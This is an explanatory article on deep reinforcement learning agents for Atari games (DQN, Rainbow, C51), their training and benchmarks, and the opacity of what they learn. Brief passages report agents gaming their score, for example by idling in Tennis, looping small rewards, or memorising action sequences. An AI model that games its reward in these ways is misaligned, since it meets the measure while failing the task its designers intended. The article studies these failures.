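# Deep reinforcement learning from raw pixels: DQN, Agent57, MuZero and the safety problem of their opacity

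## How an agent learns to act from pixels, and what makes it opaque

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable settings) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The best-known test is a collection of video games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. Between 2013 and 2015, researchers at the AI company DeepMind showed that a single algorithm, the deep Q-network or DQN, could learn to play dozens of these games from the screen image and the score alone. A successor, Agent57, later passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, and another, MuZero, learned to plan ahead without access to the rules.

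These agents learn their strategies through training, so nobody has written them down. Training produces a network with more than a million numerical parameters, and a person can't tell from reading them why the agent moved left. This hardly matters in a game, but it matters much more when similar methods control a robot or another machine that can do damage. Atari agents are convenient for studying this problem because their worlds are small and an experimenter can rerun or alter them at will.

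### States, rewards and Q-values

An agent is a program that observes, acts and is trained to collect reward. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. A state contains everything that affects what happens next, so a single Atari screen is not a full state. A still image of the table-tennis game Pong, for example, does not show which way the ball is moving. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues therefore gave the network a stack of four recent images at a time in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), the paper that made DQN famous.

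Grabbing the nearest reward is usually a poor strategy, since the consequences of an action may take thousands of steps to arrive. Agents of this kind are instead trained to maximise the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and Mnih and colleagues set it to 0.99. Their agent made 15 decisions per second of play, so a point 100 decisions away, or just under seven seconds, counted about 37% as much as an immediate point.

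The Q-value of an action in a given state is the discounted return that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Mnih and colleagues plotted these values for a trained network during a rally in Pong, where the reward is +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. While the ball was approaching the agent's paddle, every action had a value of about 0.7. When the paddle had to move up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would have lost the point.

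The highest Q-values that any policy could achieve, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right]$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward that follows, $s'$ the next state, $a'$ any action available there, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over possible next states. The equation says that the best return from an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent that knew $Q^*$ would only have to take the action with the highest value each time. The equation can also be used to find $Q^*$. If we start with arbitrary guesses and repeatedly replace each one with the right-hand side of the equation, the guesses in principle converge on the true values.

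In practice there are far too many states for a table of guesses. The console's working memory holds 1,024 bits, which allows more than $10^{300}$ configurations. A game reaches only a tiny fraction of them, but still too many for an agent to visit each one often enough to learn its value separately. The agent therefore needs a function that generalises from the states it has met to similar ones. It also has to keep exploring. The usual method, $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, is to take a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. An agent that learns in this way, from experience alone and with no explicit predictor of what its actions lead to, is model-free. A model-based agent has such a predictor, either supplied to it or learned.

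### From hand-made features to a convolutional network

Before DQN, the generalising function usually worked on features that people had designed. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tried several such schemes in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. The simplest divided the screen into a grid of 16 by 14 tiles and recorded whether each of 128 colours was present in each tile, which gives 28,672 yes-or-no features. The agent learned a weight for each feature and added up the weights of those present. Scores were modest, but people could interpret every weight, for example as "this colour in this corner is worth a little when the joystick goes left".

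A convolutional network learns its features instead. Its first layer slides small filters across the image, each of which responds wherever a particular local pattern occurs, such as an edge or a patch of brightness. The next layers apply filters to the previous layer's responses, so their units can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The final layers combine these responses into one Q-value per action. Training adjusts the filters together with the other weights and keeps whatever helps to predict reward. The layer sizes that Mnih and colleagues give for DQN work out to about 1.7 million weights, none of which comes with an explanation of what it does.

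High scores do not always require this trade. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out that a later and richer set of hand-designed features matched DQN in several games. Because DQN's network learns its own features, nobody has to design them, but there is also no guarantee that a person will understand them.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

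Nearly all of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare and colleagues built on an emulator, a program that imitates the old Atari console on a modern computer. The ALE gives the agent a frame of 160 by 210 pixels, accepts one of 18 joystick actions, and returns the change in the game's score since the last frame as the reward. An episode runs from the start of a game until it ends or reaches a time limit. The researchers chose Atari games because the games are varied, people find them interesting, and independent companies designed them, so no researcher could shape the test to suit a favourite method.

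The emulator produces 60 frames a second at normal speed. Training runs since DQN have typically lasted 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. (Mnih and colleagues write of 50 million because they count only the frames on which the agent chose an action, and each action was held for four frames.) The emulator can run a hundred times faster than the console did, which cuts the 38 days to about nine hours, but the network's calculations add much more time than that.

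The game score is a convenient reward, but an agent can score highly without playing well. In Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing scored higher than all their learning agents, because an agent that never serves never loses a point. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what a human player would consider the purpose of the game.

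The emulator had a less visible flaw. The original ALE was deterministic. Every game began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always produced the same result, so an agent could do well by memorising a sequence without responding to the screen. To show how far this could go, Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm they call the Brute. It stores every history of play in a tree, follows the best branch found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to find a better one. It cannot apply what it learns in one history to another. In earlier work, under a different protocol, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

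Their remedy was sticky actions. At every frame, with a probability of 25%, the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. A command thus sometimes takes effect a frame or two late, which a player who watches the screen can absorb and a memorised sequence cannot. Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games, with and without the change, and obtained these average scores:

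| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders the Brute scored roughly twice as high as DQN, and the score alone did not reveal that the Brute was not reacting to the screen. DQN's own scores barely changed when sticky actions were added, which is fair evidence that it was reacting to the screen in these games. Sticky actions do not test which parts of the screen it was reacting to. They have since become common practice. For example, Dopamine, a software framework for this research introduced in *Dopamine* (2018), turns them on by default.

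### The human-normalised score

Raw scores mean little across games, since a good result is 20 points in Pong and tens of thousands in Atlantis. Researchers therefore convert them to a scale on which random play is 0% and a human reference player is 100%:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reprints the 2015 DQN paper's scores of 1.7 points for random play, 31.8 for the human and 401.2 for DQN. DQN beats random play by 399.5 points and the human beats it by 30.1, so DQN's lead is 1,327% of the human's.

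The "human" in this formula was one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes, with the sound off. A different player would have changed the scale considerably. Bellemare and colleagues had used a beginner, who averaged 156 points in Seaquest, where the professional averaged 20,182. In the shooting game Assault, the 2015 tester scored 1,496, but *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) lists a human score of 742 in a comparison that allows half an hour of play. Measured against the lower figure, DQN's result in Assault would rise from 246% to about 604%. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) still uses the same formula. It is good enough for ranking agents under one protocol, but it is a weak measure of human ability and doesn't show how an agent earned its points.

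### What is opaque about such an agent

The engineers who build these agents know the architecture, the training rule, the reward and the value of every weight. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) closed *From Pixels to Actions*, their announcement of DQN, with the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." But creating something does not guarantee understanding it, and people who had created DQN still lacked a human-understandable account of it. This lack is called "opacity", and it covers three different kinds of ignorance.

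One reason the agent is opaque is that we don't know what its network represents. The last hidden layer of DQN turns each situation into 512 numbers, a vector that researchers call the latent state. In Pong, those numbers might encode the ball's position, its speed, or some mixture of screen features that no language has a word for. The Q-values that the network outputs are easy to read, as the Pong rally showed, but they give only the estimated value of each action, without the reasons for it.

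Researchers may also not know what the agent pursues, meaning the outcome its behaviour keeps steering towards when circumstances change. Knowing the reward is not enough to determine this, because training reinforces whatever behaviour collected reward in the training games, and more than one aim can produce the same behaviour there. In Breakout, keeping the ball in play and breaking bricks go together through most of a game, so an agent with either aim could get a respectable score. Even the official objective differs between training and evaluation. Researchers judge agents by the plain score but train them on the discounted sum of rewards because, as Machado and colleagues report, agents generally score better that way.

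Finally, we don't know what the agent will do in situations unlike those it trained on. The Brute, by contrast, has a tree of remembered histories that anyone can read, and a reader can tell in advance that a single delayed action will leave it lost. Before running the test, Machado and colleagues expected it to collapse. DQN had nothing comparable to read, so they had to run the games to find out how it would perform. It passed, but the test only covered delayed actions, so its scores under sticky actions don't show how it would play if the colours or layout of the screen changed.

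This last kind of ignorance directly affects anyone who has to decide whether to use an agent. The other two matter largely because knowing an agent's representations and aims would help predict what it will do in untested cases. Researchers have three main ways of gaining such knowledge, which differ in how much they can reveal.

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect the network's output. Researchers calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, or they blur one patch of the image at a time and record the effect. The map is only loose evidence of what the network represents, because it shows where the output is sensitive but not how the network represents what is there. In Pong, such maps failed to expose agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

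Linear probes test whether a network's internal activations contain particular information. A researcher records the activations over many frames, notes a known quantity for each frame, such as the ball's height, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict that quantity. If the predictions are accurate on new frames, the network contains the information in an accessible form, but that information may not influence what the agent does.

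To find out whether a representation influences an agent's behaviour, researchers have to make a causal intervention. They alter an internal activation, or an element of the game itself, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) suits this work because it can save and restore the complete state of a game, so researchers can replay the same moment with a single difference. Overwriting an activation tests whether the agent uses a representation. Separating two things that always occurred together in training, such as a goal and its usual location, tests which of them the agent pursues. Interventions also give direct evidence about behaviour in new situations, but only for the changes researchers thought to make.

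## DQN: one learning algorithm for 49 Atari games

DQN first appeared in a workshop paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which tested it on seven games. Two years later, the DeepMind team published an improved version that covered 49. The team used the same network design and training settings for every game but trained a separate network from scratch for each. A network that had learned one game could not play another well (see the textbook *Learning to Play*, 2026).

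Before DQN, neural networks had a poor record in reinforcement learning. In 1992 a program called TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself, and with some hand-picked features added it came to rival the best human players. *DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025) describes how researchers tried for the next twenty years to repeat that success elsewhere, but often ended up with bad policies or with weights that grew without limit. Most went back to weighted sums of features. DQN's main contribution was a way to keep a large network reasonably stable while it learned from its own play.

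### From the screen to an action

Atari games often draw an object only on alternate frames, so a single frame may lack a ghost or a laser. The 2013 agent chose an action on every fourth frame, and the lasers in Space Invaders blinked at a rate that made them invisible to it. Mnih and colleagues had to use every third frame for that game alone. The 2015 version fixed the problem for all games by taking the higher value of each pixel across the current frame and the one before it. It then shrank each image to an 84 by 84 grid of brightness values, so the network's stack of four images held 28,224 numbers and covered about a fifth of a second of play.

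Five layers turn these numbers into Q-values. The weight counts below follow from the layer sizes in the 2015 paper:

| Layer | Operation | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32 filters of 8×8 pixels, moved 4 pixels at a time | 32 grids of 20×20 | 8,192 |
| Second convolution | 64 filters of 4×4, moved 2 steps at a time | 64 grids of 9×9 | 32,768 |
| Third convolution | 64 filters of 3×3, moved 1 step at a time | 64 grids of 7×7 | 36,864 |
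| Hidden layer | 512 weighted sums of all 3,136 grid values | 512 numbers | 1,605,632 |
| Output layer | one weighted sum per action | up to 18 Q-values | up to 9,216 |

After every layer except the last, the network replaces negative results with zero. Without this step, the five layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. About 95% of the weights connect the last set of grids to the 512 hidden units. The 2013 network was smaller, with two convolutional layers and 256 hidden units. In both versions, one pass through the network gives the values of all the actions.

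The agent then chooses an action by the $\epsilon$-greedy rule. During training, $\epsilon$ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first 4 million frames and then stays at 0.1. The researchers set it to 0.05 for testing, so even the trained agent makes one decision in twenty at random.

### Experience replay and the target network

DQN learns through experience replay. After each decision, the agent stores a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The memory holds the latest million transitions, or about 18 hours of play. The algorithm draws 32 of them at random for each network update.

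Replay lets the agent use each transition in many updates, so it needs less experience. More importantly, it makes learning more stable. Successive frames are nearly identical, so an agent that learned from them in order would repeatedly push its weights in the same direction. Its current preferences would also determine what it learned next. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, an agent that currently favours moving left gets most of its new experience from the left-hand side, and if its preference switches to the right, its experience does too. This feedback can make the weights oscillate or diverge. Sampling at random from a large memory reduces the feedback by averaging over many past versions of the policy.

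The other device concerns the number that the network should learn to output. Nobody can supply the correct Q-value, so the algorithm builds a target from the Bellman equation, using its own estimate of the next state. In the 2015 version this estimate comes from a second copy of the network, called the target network, whose weights $\theta^-$ stay fixed for 10,000 updates at a time. The algorithm then copies the current weights $\theta$ into it and the cycle starts again. Training reduces the average squared gap between the target and the current estimate:

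$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.99, the target network's best value for the next state is 10, and the main network's estimate for the action taken is 9. The target is $1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$. The estimate is 1.9 too low, so the squared error is 3.61.

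The algorithm calculates how each weight affects the estimate and adjusts all the weights slightly, so that the estimate rises from 9 towards 10.9. It treats the target as a constant. With a table of values and a step size of 0.1, the new estimate would be exactly 9.19. In a network the change is less predictable, because the same weights also produce the estimates for every other state, and those change too. The 2015 version also limits the error to between −1 and 1, so an error of 1.9 changes the weights no more than an error of 1 would. If the action had ended the game, there would be no next state, so the target would be 1 and the estimate of 9 would be too high by 8.

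### Why deep Q-learning can diverge

In this example, only 1 of the 10.9 points in the target is observed reward. The other 9.9 come from the network's own earlier estimate. Learning an estimate from another estimate is called bootstrapping. It is safe enough when each state has its own entry in a table, but learning can become unstable when bootstrapping is combined with function approximation, where one set of weights produces the values of all states, and off-policy learning, where the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy produced. DQN combines all three. It is off-policy because it estimates the value of always taking the best action but learns from stored moves that were chosen at random or by earlier versions of the network. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, named this combination the deadly triad.

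A two-state example that van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, take from earlier work shows how things go wrong. The first state leads to the second and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The approximator has a single weight $w$ and assigns the value $w$ to the first state and $2w$ to the second. Now let the agent learn only from the first state. Its target is $\gamma \cdot 2w$ and its current estimate is $w$, so the error is

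$$2\gamma w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 1$, the target is 1.98 and the estimate is too low by 0.98. Raising $w$ to close the gap raises the target by nearly twice as much as the estimate, so the gap widens. At a step size of 0.1, $w$ grows by 9.8% with each update and passes 11,000 after a hundred updates. If the agent instead updated each state as often as it visited it, it would update the second state several times for each update of the first, and $w$ would settle at zero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, attributes such failures to bootstrapping methods, which typically do not minimise any fixed objective. The target in the loss above changes as the network learns, so that loss is not a fixed objective either.

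A target network slows this process down. While the copy stays fixed, so does the target, and the estimate can only approach it. But $w$ still diverges in the two-state example, because each new copy raises the target. Replay breaks up the feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues feared, but it also makes the data more off-policy, because old policies produced most of it. Neither device has been proven to make DQN converge.

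Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often the danger arises by running variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They tried 336 combinations of settings, with three runs of about 20 million frames for each combination and game. The agents never received more than 1 point of reward at a time, so with a discount factor of 0.99 no true Q-value could exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Estimates broke that limit in 61% of runs without a target network and in 14% with one. They often rose past a million and then came back below 100, and no run diverged to infinity. Larger networks broke the limit more often than small ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. All the variants used replay, so the experiment does not measure how much replay helps.

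Checking a Q-value against the limit of 100 catches only absurd forecasts. If the network estimates 60 where the true value is 20, no one can detect the error from that number alone. Plain Q-learning also tends to overestimate.

For the contribution of each device there is a direct test. The DeepMind team trained DQN with and without replay and with and without the target network, and David Silver, one of DQN's creators, presented the scores at the machine-learning conference ICLR (2015):

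| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Without replay or a target network, the Breakout agent scored about 3, little better than random play, compared with 317 when it had both. Replay helped more than the target network in every game tested except Seaquest. This fits the results of the 2013 agent, which had replay but no target network and showed no divergence on its seven games. The runs lasted 40 million frames, a fifth of the full training length, and the team reported each variant's highest average score at any point, with the best of three learning rates. Small differences in the table may therefore be due to luck, but the Breakout gap is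 too large for that.

### Results on 49 games

The 2013 agent beat a human expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but fell far short at Q*bert (1,952 to the expert's 18,900), Seaquest (1,705 to 28,010) and Space Invaders (581 to 3,690). Kumaran and Hassabis report that the 2015 version did better than earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games, and performed at over 75% of a professional tester's level in more than half of the 49. The second result is roughly what "human-level" means in the title of the 2015 paper.

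DQN's highest normalised score came in Video Pinball. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints scores of 16,257 points for random play, 17,298 for the tester and 42,684 for DQN, or 2,539% on the human-normalised scale. The percentage is so high largely because the tester beat random play by only 6%. A faster implementation of DQN in the same comparison scored 129,183 points, which works out to 10,848%.

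The scores also depended on where the game began. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* includes a test in which DQN took over from positions that had come up in human play, with half an hour of play allowed:

| Game | Usual start | Start from a human position |
|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 2,539% | −5% |
| Name This Game | 278% | 73% |
| Double Dunk | 16% | −350% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% | 0.6% |

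The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the time limit and the human reference scores changed too. In Video Pinball, the human in the second test scored lower than random play, which makes any percentage for that game nearly meaningless. But in Name This Game, DQN's raw score also dropped, from 7,257 to 5,440, although it had more time. Part of its skill there evidently depended on reaching familiar situations from a familiar start.

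DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. A human player scored 4,753 in the half-hour comparison in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. The player must climb ladders, catch a rope and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key, which brings the first points. DQN explores by occasionally moving at random, so it almost never completes this sequence. With only zero rewards in memory, the network trains on its own estimates of future reward and can't learn which actions are better.

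Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, addressed the exploration problem by letting training episodes begin at points from human games, some of them much closer to a reward. Their results were substantially better in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, another game with rare rewards. This supports the view that DQN failed at these games because it lacked useful experience. Agent57 later solved both games without human examples.

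### Reward clipping changes the objective

A network that had to predict rewards of 1 in one game and 10,000 in another would need different training settings for each. DQN avoids this by clipping rewards during training, so that any reward above 1 counts as 1 and any below −1 counts as −1. Atari scores are whole numbers, so the clipped reward shows only whether the agent gained points, lost points or neither.

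With clipped rewards, the agent learns to maximise the discounted number of times it scores minus the number of times it loses points, rather than the discounted score. In Pong the two are the same, since every point is worth 1. They differ in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. An enemy is worth 20 points at first, while a rescued diver can eventually be worth 1,000, but after clipping each counts as 1. An agent that shoots two enemies and ignores a diver therefore collects twice as much reward as one that rescues the diver and ignores the enemies.

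The engineers chose this mismatch deliberately, and Silver noted in his slides that clipping loses information about reward size. But removing clipping is not clearly an improvement. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* compares an improved DQN that used clipped rewards with one that received the true rewards and rescaled its targets automatically. Without clipping, the score in Centipede rose from 5,409 to 49,066, but in Chopper Command it fell from 5,809 to 775, slightly below random play. This may be because frequent small rewards are easier to learn from than rare large ones, so an agent can sometimes earn more points by pursuing a simpler goal. In those games clipping raises the score, but we still can't tell from the score what the agent was trained to pursue.

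### Value estimates and maps of the hidden layer

To examine what the networks had learned, Mnih and colleagues plotted the highest Q-value over 30 frames of Seaquest. The value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back once the enemy was gone. In a similar plot for Breakout in the 2015 paper, the value was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 just before the ball broke through to the top of the wall, and above 23 once it had, so the estimate reflected points that the agent had not yet earned. Both plots cover short, hand-picked stretches of play. They show that the estimates responded sensibly to events there, but not which features of the image the network used.

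The team recorded the 512 numbers in DQN's last hidden layer during two hours of its own Space Invaders play and half an hour of human play. They then plotted each game state as a dot using t-SNE, a method that arranges points with hundreds of coordinates on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. The human and DQN states fell into overlapping clusters, which suggests that the network's representation also works for situations produced by another player. Some states that looked quite different on screen but had similar expected rewards also landed close together.

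Each Q-value is a weighted sum of those same 512 numbers, so states with nearly identical numbers must receive nearly identical Q-values. Similar values among neighbouring dots are therefore expected. Because t-SNE distorts larger distances, the gap between two clusters means little. The map can show that the network separates two kinds of situation and suggest what distinguishes them, but it cannot show which feature the network used to separate them or whether the agent's choices depend on that feature.

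Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, turned such maps into a tool for studying the policy. For each of three games, they recorded 120,000 states, made a t-SNE map of the hidden layer, and coloured the dots by facts they extracted from the emulator, such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen. They could click on any dot to see its screen and a saliency map, and follow the agent's path from one cluster to the next.

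In Breakout, three clusters held states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. The agent stayed in these clusters until it finished the tunnel, then moved to clusters in which the ball bounced around above or below the bricks. One cluster contained states produced by an emulator bug that lets the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. The network valued these states as highly as those with a real tunnel, and the researchers took this as a sign that it represents how the game behaves as well as how it looks. Their Pacman agent collected the four bonus items in a fixed order and at very regular times, a habit that a deterministic emulator would not discourage.

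The Seaquest agent scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. It never explored the bottom of the screen and never carried more than two divers. Collecting a diver did not raise its value estimates. In one example, the saliency map highlighted a diver and the agent shot at it as if it were an enemy. In another, the diver did not register at all. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this partly to the long delay before rescuing divers earns a bonus, and partly to reward clipping, which shrinks that bonus in the objective the agent is trained on.

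*Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016) also claims that DQN learns an internal model of its game without being trained to. The evidence is that the clusters follow the course of play, with clear entrances and exits. However, successive frames look alike, so even an untrained network would probably place many of them close together. A map from such a network would be a useful comparison. The clusters may also be unreliable because, as the paper acknowledges, standard clustering methods assume that data points are independent, and successive game states are not.

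The clusters did help to some degree in spotting bad games early. Zahavy and colleagues recorded which moves between clusters were typical of the agent's best and worst games, then watched 60 new games. Whenever the moves began to look more like those of the worst games, they marked the point at which a human should take over. Games in which this never happened scored higher than the average of all 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. No human actually took over, so the experiment does not show that intervening would have raised the score.

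Zahavy and colleagues also used their saliency maps to suggest why agents stalled in Breakout. A player who clears the wall of bricks gets a second one, but the best agents of the time stopped at around 450 points, roughly what the first wall is worth. That is short of the maximum attainable score, which Kumaran and Hassabis had credited the tunnel strategy with achieving. The new screen looks like the old one except for the score at the top, and the saliency maps showed that DQN's estimates were sensitive to the score pixels. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the agent relied on those digits and could not cope when the same bricks appeared with an unfamiliar score. To test this, they proposed training an agent that never receives the score pixels.

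## Rainbow: six changes to DQN combined

By 2017, researchers had published several modifications to DQN, each aimed at a particular fault. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six of them in one agent, then removed each in turn to see what it contributed. The combined agent reached a median human-normalised score of 223% over 57 games, compared with 79% for DQN. It matched DQN's final median after 7 million frames of training instead of 200 million.

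### Double Q-learning and overestimation

DQN builds its target from the highest estimated value in the next state. If ten actions are available there, all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then every estimate is right on average. But the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, so the target is about 1.5 too high. The excess would be 0.56 with two actions and 1.82 with all 18 joystick actions. The inflated estimate then enters the targets for earlier states, and the error spreads.

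Suppose the estimates for $m$ equally good actions average out to the true value but have a mean squared error of $C$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* proves that the highest estimate must then exceed the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, whether or not the errors are random. For ten actions and $C=1$, that minimum is one third.

Double Q-learning corrects this by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. If the first set overrates an action by luck, the second set's independent error is still zero on average, so the bias in the ten-action example disappears. Double DQN approximates the idea with the two networks that DQN already has. The main network (weights $\theta$) picks the action and the target network (weights $\theta^-$) supplies its value:

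$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

DQN overestimated its returns in all 49 games in the original comparison. This does no harm if the excess is the same for every action, because the ranking of actions stays the same. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly inflated values. But in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell just as its estimates rose sharply. Double DQN, with every other setting unchanged, raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%. The effect varied by game, with Road Runner rising from 233% to 617% and Centipede falling from 63% to 21%.

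### Prioritised replay, duelling networks, multi-step returns and noisy networks

DQN samples its memory uniformly, so it replays transitions it already predicts well as often as those it gets badly wrong. Prioritised replay draws each transition with a probability proportional to the size of its last error raised to some power. Hessel and colleagues used a power of 0.5, so the agent draws a transition with an error of 4 twice as often as one with an error of 1. New transitions enter the memory with the highest priority. But if an outcome is partly random, its errors stay large, and the agent may keep replaying it when there is little left to learn.

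A duelling network deals with states in which the choice of action hardly matters, such as the moments in Pong when the ball is still far away. DQN has to learn the value of each action there separately. The duelling network splits after its convolutional layers into one stream that estimates the value $V$ of the state and another that estimates the advantage $A$ of each of the $N$ actions:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

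If the state is worth 0.7 and the three actions have advantages of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, their Q-values are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. An update that raises $V$ raises all three, so the agent also learns something about the actions it did not take. Subtracting the average advantage determines how each Q-value is divided between the streams. Otherwise, the network could add any amount to $V$ and subtract it from every advantage without changing the Q-values.

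Multi-step returns speed up the spread of reward information. With DQN's one-step target, a reward that arrives three decisions from now cannot affect the present estimate until the estimates in between have changed. Rainbow uses three observed rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+3},a')$$

With rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and a best later value of 10, the target is 0.98 + 9.70 = 10.68, so the reward affects the target immediately. But the second and third actions come from memory and may have been random or chosen by an older policy, in which case the target partly reflects those choices. Hessel and colleagues tried one, three and five steps, and three worked best by the end of training.

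Noisy networks replace the random moves of $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, which had failed in Montezuma's Revenge. Each fully connected layer, which would normally compute $Wx+b$ from its input $x$, adds a random term:

$$y = Wx + b + (W_{\text{noisy}} \odot \epsilon^w)\,x + b_{\text{noisy}} \odot \epsilon^b$$

The $\epsilon$ terms are random numbers, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and training adjusts $W_{\text{noisy}}$ and $b_{\text{noisy}}$ along with the ordinary weights. The network can therefore learn to suppress the noise, and sooner in some parts of a game than in others. Rainbow always takes the action with the highest value after the noise is added, and makes no separate random moves.

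### C51: the return as a distribution

An action that always returns 5 and one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability have the same Q-value. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to tell such cases apart. In their algorithm, C51, the network outputs a probability for each of 51 possible returns per action, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10. The agent still chooses actions by their average return, which it calculates by multiplying each value by its probability and adding up the results.

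To build a training target, C51 takes the distribution for the best action in the next state, multiplies all 51 values by the discount factor and adds the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 and the value 2 has a probability of 0.2. The value becomes $1 + 0.99 \times 2 = 2.98$, which lies between the fixed values 2.8 and 3.2. C51 splits the probability between these two, with more going to the closer one, so 2.8 gets 0.11 and 3.2 gets 0.09. Values above 10 count as 10. Training then brings the network's prediction closer to this target by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

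Bellemare and colleagues show a moment in Space Invaders when three of the available actions would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. The network gave those three actions, but not the safe ones, a substantial probability of a return of 0. A Q-value would have averaged the returns from survival and defeat into a single number that matches neither outcome.

C51's output is thus more informative than DQN's, since a person can see that the network assigns a real chance of defeat to an action. The distribution describes randomness in the return. Bellemare and colleagues stress that it does not measure uncertainty about the environment, so its spread should not be read as the network's confidence. On a screen unlike anything in training, the network could output a narrow distribution and be wrong.

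C51 reached a median score of 178% and a mean of 701% over 57 games. The researchers had first published a mean of 1,010% because they had let games of Atlantis run past the usual half-hour limit. Correcting that one game lowered the mean by 309 percentage points, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

It is less clear why predicting a distribution helps an agent that acts only on the average. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that the extra predictions give the network more to learn from and that the targets are more stable. Their convergence results use a different measure of distance from the one C51 minimises, a mismatch that *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) set out to resolve. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) still found that the benefits had much less theoretical than experimental support.

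### What each component contributed

Hessel and colleagues compared Rainbow with agents that had only one or two of the changes, and then trained six versions of Rainbow with one component missing. They describe the second set of results in words and graphs:

| Component | Median when added to DQN | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | 117% | Little change in the median; helps some games, hurts others |
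| Prioritised replay | 140%, with double Q-learning | Large drop |
| Duelling network | 151%, with double Q-learning | No significant change in the median |
| Multi-step returns | No separate result | Large drop, both early and at the end |
| Distributional values | 164% | No difference for 40 million frames, then a lower median |
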